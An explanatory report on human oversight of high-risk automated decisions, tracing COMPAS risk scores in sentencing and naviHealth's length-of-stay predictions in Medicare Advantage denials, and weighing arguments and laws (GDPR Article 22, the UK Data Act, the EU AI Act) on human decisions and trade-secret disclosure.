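# Human Oversight of High-Risk Automated Decisions in Courts and Medicine, and Limited Waivers of Developers' Trade Secrets

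## What are high-risk automated decisions, and what is being proposed?

A high-risk automated decision is one that software makes about a person, with no more than nominal human involvement, and that can seriously affect the person's liberty, health or rights. Courts in the United States use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing. Hospitals use it to read scans and sort patients by urgency. Health insurers use it to estimate how much care a patient needs, and so how much they will pay for. The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" for a narrower legal category.

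Developers, the companies that design these systems, sell most of them as decision support, meaning software that gives a score or recommendation to a person whose job is to decide. The court, hospital or insurer that uses a system is its deployer. Critics doubt that the person always makes the decision, and they object that developers keep the workings of the software secret. These complaints have led to proposals that the law require a human to decide and that developers give up part of their secrecy.

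### A risk score, from training data to sentence

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or suffer a medical event. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is probably the best-known source of risk scores in American criminal courts. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS.

The chain starts with the developer's researchers and a set of old cases. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a question-and-answer sheet for government agencies, describes how the company built its general recidivism scale from data on people at the presentence or probation-intake stage. The scale predicts any arrest within two years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because they include innocent people and miss offenders whom police never arrest. Stanford Law School (2019) traced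 the training data for COMPAS's separate pretrial release scale to 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. All of them had been released, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court.

The researchers then work out which facts went together with later arrests, and how strongly. Northpointe has published the form of its violence scale:

score = − w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (problems with education and work) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

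Noncompliance here means breaking the conditions of earlier release or supervision. Each w is a weight that the company fitted to its own study data and has not published. For the general scale, Northpointe reported AUC values between 0.68 and 0.71 in a sample of 2,328 people. This means that if one randomly picks a person who was arrested again and a person who was not, the first has the higher score about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

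The software then turns the raw score into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group. A decile of 8 means that the person's raw score is higher than those of about 70 percent of the group, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of arrest. The deployer, usually a state corrections department, picks the group from eight that differ by sex and by setting (prison, jail, probation or a mixture), so the same answers can produce different deciles in different states. Wisconsin's corrections department examined this choice in a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, using 17,593 assessments from one of its divisions and 3,546 from another.

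The agency also decides which scores count as high risk. *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (Brenne, 2009) gives the cut points for the scale that predicts missed court dates as 1–4 for low, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. Agencies may change such cut points. Northpointe suggests that a rural community might start high violence risk at 7 while a city keeps it at 8 or considers 9. A person who scores 7 would then be high risk in one county and medium risk in the next solely because of local policy.

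The probation agent then interviews the defendant for the presentence report, a background document that the judge reads before sentencing. Michigan agents have completed a COMPAS assessment with every such report since February 2014, according to the state Department of Corrections' manual for judges and lawyers, *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). Michigan uses two newer risk scales, which predict arrest within three years for a violent felony and for a non-violent felony. The agent knows the defendant's answers and sees the results. Northpointe's sample printout, *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, shows bars from 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism and failure to appear, but Michigan reports only low, medium or high. An agent who disagrees can enter an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Northpointe told agencies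 to expect overrides in 8 to 15 percent of cases.

The judge comes last and has the report, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant in the room, but not the tool's weights or training data. The defendant knows what he told the agent and may learn the result, but he cannot learn how the tool got from his answers to that result. Michigan officials say the results should shape the supervision plan but not drive the recommendation between prison and a sentence in the community. After a pilot with almost 350 reports in Kalamazoo County, two judges wrote that the assessments had not changed their sentences and had only helped them fit probation terms to the person. Nobody in the pilot appears to have tested the judges' account. In Wisconsin, by contrast, a trial judge referred to the risk scores when he sentenced Eric Loomis, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016.

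### A length-of-stay prediction, from model to denial

The medical example comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public health insurance that Americans receive at 65. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve care before the patient gets it. Many also review stays in progress and stop paying when they judge that the patient no longer needs to be there.

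Several insurers hired a contractor, naviHealth, to manage care after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need that care. In May 2023, Christine Huberty, an attorney who represents older patients in Wisconsin, told U.S. senators that a computer bases the predicted length of stay on "millions of past beneficiary data points" rather than on the patient's plan of care or doctors' advice (*Senate Hearing 118-144*).

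*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care, based on the experience of "similar patients". The patient's attorney said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, very probably describe the same case, since their figure is identical. They report that two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimate in asserting that the patient, a woman named Walter, had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had contracted the work out to naviHealth.

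The people in this chain see quite different things:

| Who acts | What they do | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model from past patients' records | The data and the method, but not this patient |
| Contractor's care coordinator | Runs the prediction and contacts the family | The patient's file and the predicted stay |
| Contractor's medical director | Judges whether the patient still meets the criteria | The file and the prediction, usually without an examination |
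| Nursing home staff | Treat the patient and supply records | The patient, but not the model |
| Patient and family | Accept the denial, pay or appeal | The notice and the date on which payment stops |

Gloria Bent told the Senate hearing that her husband entered a nursing facility on June 14, 2022, after brain surgery. Before the staff there had evaluated him, a naviHealth coordinator told her that he would go home on July 4. She did not say how the company chose that date, so her testimony does not prove that an algorithm set it. The family received three notices that payment would stop, won two appeals and lost the third.

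### How support turns into decision

The algorithm in Walter's case was nominally decision support, because a medical director gave an opinion on her condition. The insurers that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned all likewise say that software may approve requests but only a physician may issue a final denial on medical grounds.

Suppose the physician has a file with a predicted discharge on day 17, and an employer that measures how closely reviewers follow the predictions. (The subcommittee's staff cite press reports that UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, set performance goals of this kind.) The physician can agree with the prediction just by signing, but disagreeing requires an argument, takes more time and worsens the physician's performance figure. A conscientious physician will sometimes disagree anyway, but one who never does has left the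 decision to the software, even though a person signs every denial. Decision support has then become an automated decision, without any change to the code or company policy.

It is hard to say how often this happens, and the documents are not conclusive. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee heard that one automation model had sped up handling and increased denials in tests. According to the minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original review had missed. If that is right, the software made the clinicians more accurate. The insurer's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022, and naviHealth took over the work during that period. The subcommittee's staff concede that their data cannot separate the effect of the software from that of human discretion.

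More recent figures make it harder to believe that first reviews are careful. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited federal inspectors' finding, based on requests from June 2024, that the company had reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials for such admissions. Patients and doctors presumably appeal their strongest cases, and they contested fewer than one in ten denials across Medicare Advantage in 2022, so the finding does not show that nearly every denial was wrong. It also does not show whether a machine or a person made the mistakes. The senators asked the company whether its policy still barred AI from making a final denial.

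### In the loop, or watching from outside it

"Human in the loop" usually means that no individual decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, for example by approving it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, since there is no output without the human contribution. They compare a human "on the loop" to a switch. In that arrangement, the system produces decisions by default and the person can step in to stop or change them, as when a computer allows ten seconds for a veto before proceeding.

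By this definition, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if it has become so routine that a physician signs without reading. "Human in the loop" therefore describes a person's position in a process and not the quality of their work, as Baum and Laux themselves insist.

Human oversight is a broader term that covers monitoring a system and being able to intervene, in one case or across many. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, illustrate it with software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the software's finding on a scan protects that patient, while a senior radiologist who audits past diagnoses, or a safety officer who checks whether the software's accuracy is slipping, protects later patients. Supervision across many cases can reveal faults that no single case could, such as a higher error rate in one group of patients,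 but it usually comes too late for the person whose scan the software misread. Similarly, in the courts, a judge looks at one defendant's score, while a state agency can compare thousands of scores with later arrests. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly arranged oversight of either kind can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent.

### What the developer keeps secret

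A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights in the COMPAS formula are an example, because a rival who had them could copy the product without paying for the research.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it for a limited number of years. A trade secret has no expiry date, but its owner has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. Trade secret protection ends permanently once the information becomes public, which is why developers resist even small disclosures.

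Privacy, which people often confuse with trade secrecy, protects the defendant or patient rather than the company. The COMPAS weights reveal nothing about any individual, so a developer cannot cite privacy as a reason to withhold them. The records used to set the weights do contain personal information, such as arrests and family histories. A request for those records raises both privacy and trade secrecy problems, and removing names would help only with privacy.

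### The two proposals

Under the human oversight proposal, the law would require a person to decide every high-risk case in which a court, hospital or health insurer uses software to score someone or recommend an outcome. That person could still consult the software, but no sentence, refusal of coverage or comparable decision could take effect until a person had made it.

Under the proposed limited confidentiality waiver, developers of such systems would agree to let named people inspect specified secret material for a stated purpose, while keeping it secret from everyone else. Courts already do something similar with protective orders, which let one side in a lawsuit see confidential material but forbid any other use or disclosure of it.

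The proposals address a shared concern that people who cannot learn how a system works may be unable to tell when it is wrong. This applies to reviewers and to defendants or patients who want to challenge it. Michigan's corrections department, for example, tells judges that the violence scale leaves out the current offense, so people who have committed sexual assault or domestic violence will sometimes appear to be low risk. Knowing this, a judge who might otherwise have taken a low rating at face value can question it and ask for a more specific test.

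Or imagine that a clerk enters 17 as the age at a defendant's first arrest when the right figure is 27. The defense lawyer can tell from the published formula that the mistake raises her client's violence score, but without the weights she cannot calculate whether it moved the score from medium to high. The agency could correct the entry and run the software again, but she still would not know whether the weight on age at first arrest was too large to begin with. Finding that out requires the developer's material, or at least enough access to test the system properly.

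Still, a person can accept either proposal and reject the other. A judge can weigh a score against the rest of the file without knowing the formula, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that someone has tested whether it works. Someone persuaded by this might want a human to make the decision but see no need for the waiver. Someone who suspects instead that hurried reviewers add more errors than they remove might prefer to have experts inspect a system thoroughly and then let it run without a person signing off on every case.

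## Why should a person make the final decision?

People who want the law to require a human decision give at least five reasons: a person can notice facts that the model never received, the decision should be based on the individual rather than a group average, someone must be accountable for it, the person it affects deserves a hearing, and the decision must be open to challenge. Some of these reasons don't concern accuracy. A defendant might object to a sentence chosen by a computer even if a judge would have given him the same one, and improving the computer would not address his objection.

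In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examined most of these reasons and concluded that none of them justifies a general right. He wrote about decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, so his objections apply to hospitals only in part.

### Noticing facts that the model never received

The argument goes like this:

1. A model uses only the inputs that its developer chose, and these are sometimes wrong or leave out something important.
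2. A person who examines the case can discover the problem, often by talking to the defendant or patient.
3. Reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.
4. So decisions will be more accurate if a person has the final say.

Huq takes his example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check using data from the web wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

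The weak point is the claim that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Huq cites two studies in which overrides by probation officers made risk predictions less accurate. He also imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor" who, unlike Catherine Taylor, was correctly refused but appeals anyway with a story that the reviewer cannot easily check. Wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Mistaken reversals can also harm other people. Someone released on bail may commit a violent crime, and welfare money may go to someone who needs it less.

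If a model leaves out something relevant, Huq would rather improve the model, which helps everyone in the same position, than rely on officials to spot the omission case by case. That does little for Taylor, who needs somewhere to live now. But she only needs someone who can correct her record and run the check again, not someone to make the decision.

The argument for a human decision is stronger when a case involves relevant facts that the system doesn't record. Suppose a man with a long record of burglary has just lost the use of his legs. A developer would probably never include such a rare fact, but any judge would see that it matters. Unfortunately, judges also give weight to irrelevant facts.

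### Answering to the individual

A criminal sentence should depend on what the defendant did, and a medical treatment on what is wrong with the patient. A risk score, however, is based on what happened to other people with similar traits. A judge or doctor can consider the individual case, so they should make the final decision.

But people generalize too. A judge who thinks that unemployed young men tend to reoffend is using a group average, and probably a rougher one than the software's. Doctors choose drugs based on how well those drugs worked in other patients. Huq adds that governments rely on population-wide evidence for seat belt laws and school vaccination rules, and he does not see why such evidence should be inadequate for bail predictions.

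Huq accepts that findings about the past are different from predictions, and he adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain why. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who can't see the laptop, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen was not in fact blue, the owner was just unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on the actual screen. Similarly, a witness who saw a theft gives a court evidence that depends on what the defendant did, which a theft rate among people like the defendant cannot provide. Huq thinks this matters mainly for deterrence, because people could not avoid prison by staying honest if courts convicted them on statistics about their group.

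A criminal sentence punishes a past act and often also reflects a guess about future ones. The demand for individual treatment is therefore a strong objection to using a score to decide how much punishment someone deserves, but a weak one to using it to decide, for example, how often he must meet a probation officer. Michigan's violence scale ignores the current offense, so it could not measure what the offender deserves even if its predictions were perfect.

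### Being answerable

When a decision seriously harms someone, somebody should have to explain it and take the consequences. Software cannot lose its job, pay damages or feel ashamed, so a person should make the decision. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, makes the related point that a jury's decision in a criminal trial shows that its members are willing to be accountable for a punishment.

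The person who makes the final decision risks being blamed for something they could not control. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator is a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by taking the blame for its failures.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work, and two junior pilots suddenly had to fly a type of plane they had mostly monitored. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and turned off the stall warning, which then came back whenever he correctly lowered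 the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever Uber's software was driving.

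A medical director who signs denials all day, under pressure to follow the predictions, is in much the same position as the safety driver. Her signature lets the insurer say that a physician made the decision, and blame her if a denial later proves indefensible.

Blame does not always land on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display told technicians that no dose had gone out. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing, apart from patients' reports of pain, and that the facts emerged slowly, after months of inquiry. A radiologist who misses a tumor that the software also missed is worse placed than those technicians, since she had the scan in front of her. (Elish writes about public blame and not legal liability,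 though she expects the first to influence the second.)

A defender of human decisions can reply that people should be responsible for what they control. The developer would answer for the design, the hospital for staffing and training, and the reviewer for what she could see and change. This seems right, but it weakens the case for involving a person in every decision. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, for example, had to answer for its machine even though nobody had chosen to give the overdoses.

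### Getting a hearing

Someone who faces prison or the loss of medical care should be able to give reasons to whoever decides. Giving reasons is pointless unless the listener can understand them and might decide differently because of them. If software can do neither, only a person can give a proper hearing. The Supreme Court of Pakistan wrote in 2025 that people will accept justice as legitimate only if they think another human being has listened to them, understood them and "acted with conscience".

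Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, quotes this decision with approval in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), but makes a stronger claim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN committee that interprets the covenant treats this right as absolute. Satterthwaite considers that such a tribunal requires access to a human judge. She would not make an exception for small claims, because a poor litigant may depend heavily on the outcome.

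The covenant does not mention machines, so this is Satterthwaite's interpretation, and her reports as Special Rapporteur do not bind governments. Shany (2023) treats the right to a human decision as a candidate for a new human right and asks whether its advocates have justified it as advocates of earlier rights did, with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Satterthwaite would presumably answer that the covenant already contains the right.

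Some of the judges she consulted said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. That is true of a risk score, which cannot take in an argument, but less certain of a language model, which can read a defendant's statement and revise its recommendation. An advocate of human hearings might instead have to argue that a suitable response is not the same as understanding, or that the listener should be someone who knows what punishment would be like. Chakravarti emphasizes that jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place and have to consider what kind of doubt they feel as well as how much.

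Huq objects that many real hearings are nothing like this. The defendant stands before a powerful stranger who ranks him quickly, airs his failings in public and may dislike him. Some people might find a machine less humiliating. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, have said that it is easier to talk to because they do not feel judged. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human listener is partly a habit that the next generation will not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences may shift toward machines.

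Bad hearings are a reason to improve hearings, though, and even a bad one gives the defendant a chance to say something nobody expected. An arrangement that keeps the hearing but leaves the reasoning to an AI system is more worrying. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, which is meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling, and the state agency would investigate any disagreement. The plan would satisfy a rule that requires only a person's signature, but the referee could sign without weighing anything the claimant said. Satterthwaite reports a related warning from UNESCO that judges may end up explaining why they departed from the system's output instead of explaining their decisions.

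### Challenging the result

Every way of making decisions produces mistakes, and a person harmed by one should be able to contest it. To do that, they need a stated reason for the decision and someone with the power to reverse it. Software that gives only a score provides neither. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. The right would be modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

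In *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, Elie Mystal (2026) describes human courts as deeply unfair to Black Americans. He still objects to proprietary AI, arguing that nobody can expose its reasoning or challenge it on appeal, and that its owners can alter it in secret.

According to Huq, an ordinary defendant finds the criminal justice system about as baffling as an algorithm, and human minds are opaque as well. Huq has a point, because a judge's written reasons may not be her real ones. Still, an appeal court can compare those reasons with the evidence and the law and reverse her if they are unsound, which it cannot do when an algorithm gives only a number.

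The need to challenge decisions supports a right of appeal to a person, which is not quite the same as a right to have a person decide in the first place. An insurer could let software refuse a claim as long as a doctor reconsidered it whenever the patient objected. But few people object, as the low rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage suggests. The need to challenge decisions also supports disclosure at least as much as it supports human decisions. A defendant may be better off with an automated decision that his lawyer can inspect than with a judge who relies on a secret score.

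### How much judges and doctors disagree

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. He would have auditors test the system as a whole instead of having an official recheck individual results. He calls the idea tentative and leaves the details of privacy, equality and due process to later work. Its appeal depends a good deal on how badly people do the same job.

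In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. Huq cites a study by Crystal Yang, which found that they doubled and that a defendant could receive an extra six months because of being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased.

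Doctors disagree as well. In a 1994 study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. The most cautious would have sent 65 percent of the women without cancer for immediate further tests, and the least cautious only 11 percent.

When judges or doctors disagree this much, some of them must be wrong, but a machine that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time. If the guidelines were too harsh, they were too harsh for everyone, and the lenient judges were correcting them. Huq concedes that disparities alone do not prove that a system is flawed. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) rejects the general claim that machines will decide better because humans decide badly, partly because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

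### If the machine is more accurate

Suppose that the machine really does make fewer mistakes than the people who would review it. The hope that reviewers will notice missing facts then loses most of its force, for arithmetical reasons. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

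e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

and review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s.

Suppose a machine gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 percent of the errors but wrongly changes 6 percent of the correct decisions removes 30 mistakes and adds 54, so the total rises to 124. If a better machine gets only 20 wrong, a reviewer who still corrects 30 percent of the errors removes 6 mistakes, and she does net harm if she wrongly changes more than 6 of the other 980 decisions. As machines improve, reviewers have to accept their decisions except in cases as obvious as that of the burglar who can no longer walk. Experiments with judges and clinicians can show whether they manage this.

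The other arguments hold up better because they do not depend on the error rate in the same way:

- **A hearing** still matters to someone who wants a person to listen, but it may have a price. On the figures above, giving everyone a human decision would cost 24 additional mistakes per thousand, and anyone who thinks this worthwhile should be prepared to say so.
- **Challenge** remains necessary for the 20 people whom even the better machine gets wrong.
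- **Answerability** remains necessary too, although a company or agency can often provide it without a person in each decision.
- **Individual treatment** survives when the question is what someone did or deserves, and mostly fails when the question is what will happen next.

Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more critical of the right as it now stands in European law. He concludes that it has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and that the law should do more to foster human agency than just put a person in the loop. That conclusion goes too far if it means giving up on human judges, because sentencing is not mainly a problem of accuracy.

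### Sentencing

Later events can show whether software correctly predicted a defendant's arrest within two years, but they cannot show whether four years was the right sentence for a robbery. The judge has to decide how serious the crime was, how far the offender's circumstances excuse him, and whether to show mercy, and she does this publicly, on behalf of everyone else. If she hands the question to a model trained on past sentences, she learns what other judges have done, which may be useful, but she has not made the judgment the public appointed her to make.

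Huq agrees with more of this than one might expect. He says machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks include many questions in civil and criminal trials. He finds the mercy argument unconvincing, since nobody has a right to mercy, but he wants machines to make predictions, not to decide what people deserve.

His real disagreement with Satterthwaite is over detention. She recommends that predictive analytics never be a basis for prosecution or detention, while he thinks bail decisions suit machines. Her position is hard to reconcile with American bail practice, in which judges already jail people based on their own predictions. Having a judge make the prediction does not make it acceptable to detain someone for what he might do, and if such detention is acceptable, more accurate predictions should mean fewer needless detentions.

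### Medicine

A patient with a persistent cough wants to know whether she has cancer. She does not need the radiologist to express a public judgment about it, and if the software is right more often, a radiologist who insists on overruling it may harm her. Unlike a defendant, who cannot choose who sentences him, a patient who knows the error rates can also consent to the machine's reading or ask for a doctor's. Her consent is real only if the hospital offers both and is honest about how they compare, and an unconscious patient in an emergency room cannot consent.

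Choosing a treatment is more complicated than making a diagnosis. Whether a patient should spend their last months having chemotherapy depends on what they want from those months, and data on earlier patients cannot settle that. But this is a stronger reason for the patient to decide, with a doctor's help, than for the doctor to decide.

Decisions about insurance coverage have more in common with sentencing than with medical treatment. A patient in a nursing home has not agreed to let a predicted discharge date govern her care, and her insurer may save money by refusing to pay. Even if the prediction is usually accurate, she has good reason to want a person who will listen to her, explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

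## Which laws require a human decision, and what counts as one?

Laws on automated decisions differ mainly in what they require of the human. European data protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to overrule a high-risk system, but not that a person decide each case. Some American states reserve certain decisions for a judge or physician, often without defining how much thought that person must give them.

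### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the company involved. An organization can therefore violate Article 22 even if the person affected never complains.

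An organization may leave a decision to software only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

The rules are stricter for health data. A fully automated decision may use such data only if the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A European insurer's contract with a patient would therefore not be enough to justify letting software refuse nursing care because of a diagnosis.

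Police and criminal courts fall mostly under a separate EU directive from 2016. It contains a similar prohibition, but national law can authorize exceptions as long as the person can obtain human intervention.

### When the score is already the decision

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because an organization can add a person at the end of the process and call the decision human. In the SCHUFA case, that person worked for a different company.

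SCHUFA is a German firm that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. The firm disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not reveal which facts it used or how much weight it gave them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

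If this had been right, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not made an automated decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU ruled instead that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with a low score in almost all cases. Producing the score was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and the German court seriously doubted that national law supplied a valid one.

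The ruling depends on that finding about banks, as a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The ruling does not give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also makes the legality of SCHUFA's work depend on how its customers behave, which SCHUFA may not be able to control.

The ruling has no force in the United States, but its test can be applied to decisions made there. Two Michigan judges wrote that risk assessments had not changed their sentences. If they were right, they did not draw strongly on the scores. A medical director who stops payment on the predicted day in almost every case does draw strongly on the prediction, even if she signs each denial.

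It is hard to measure people's reliance on a score by how often they follow it. When a score is very accurate, a careful reviewer will agree with it nearly every time, and her record will look the same as that of a colleague who never opens the file. The only way to tell them apart is to look at how they work.

### What counts as taking part

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that European data protection regulators' guidelines require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider information other than the software's output. If an employee applies automated profiles to people without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as automated.

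This test is sensible but hard to enforce. Organizations must tell people about automated decisions that fall under Article 22, but a company that believes its reviewers play a meaningful role may conclude that it doesn't have to. People who don't know about the software can hardly dispute whether the reviewers did anything. Levitina proposes that organizations always disclose the software and how much the human contributed. She also objects that the GDPR sets no quality standards for the human's part of the decision, so reviewers with full authority could still add their own biases.

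Article 22 had not changed by late October 2026, although the European Commission had proposed weakening it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the idea, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, and a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The matter is not settled, because negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on their own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

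Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules. These let organizations fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and have a human intervene on request. Significant decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still cannot be fully automated, with narrow exceptions.

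The British Act treats a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations about what qualifies.

The main practical difference is that the EU rule normally involves a person before the decision takes effect, whereas many people in Britain will get a human only if they ask for one. Few patients appeal denials in Medicare Advantage, so most people probably won't ask.

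### The power to overrule

The AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, emphasizes that this means a human must be able to override the system, not that a human must be present. (Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, though his reading matches the wording of the article.) In the case of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the person overseeing it must be able to:

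- understand what the software can and cannot do, such as which kinds of bleeding it tends to miss, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing that "low probability" does not mean "healthy"
- disregard or override the output in a particular case
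- stop the system.

The developer can build these abilities into the product or specify measures for the hospital to take. The effort required depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system operates. Alertness is hard to design for, because a developer can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how closely a radiologist looks at the last scan of a night shift.

Article 26 therefore gives the deployer duties as well. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions for using the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system's performance, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. In areas such as justice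 and access to public services, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

A hospital could meet all of these duties without anyone approving individual results. Suppose software decides the order in which patients see a specialist, while a trained senior doctor watches the queue and can change it or switch the software off. This may satisfy the AI Act, but unless an exception applies, it could still violate Article 22 of the GDPR, because the order can seriously affect a patient and nobody took part in deciding it.

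For judges, the Act's preamble goes further than its articles. It states that AI can support judicial decisions but that the final decision must remain a human one. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but does not create duties by itself.

Bauer argues that a regulator can see that a hospital assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is poor evidence that the overseer can actually use their power to overrule the software.

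### Which court and medical systems are high-risk

There are two routes to high-risk status, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain. Some systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety laws already regulate. Others have an intended use in one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include the administration of justice. For courts and medicine, the results look roughly like this:

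| System | Status under the AI Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case | High-risk (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Software that helps police or similar authorities assess the risk of reoffending | High-risk (Annex III), unless the Act bans it | December 2, 2027 |
| Emergency triage of patients | High-risk (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
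| Software that decides who is eligible for public healthcare services | High-risk (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing for health insurance | High-risk (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs an outside safety assessment as a medical device | High-risk (product safety) | August 2, 2028 |
| Software that removes names from judgments | Not high-risk | None |

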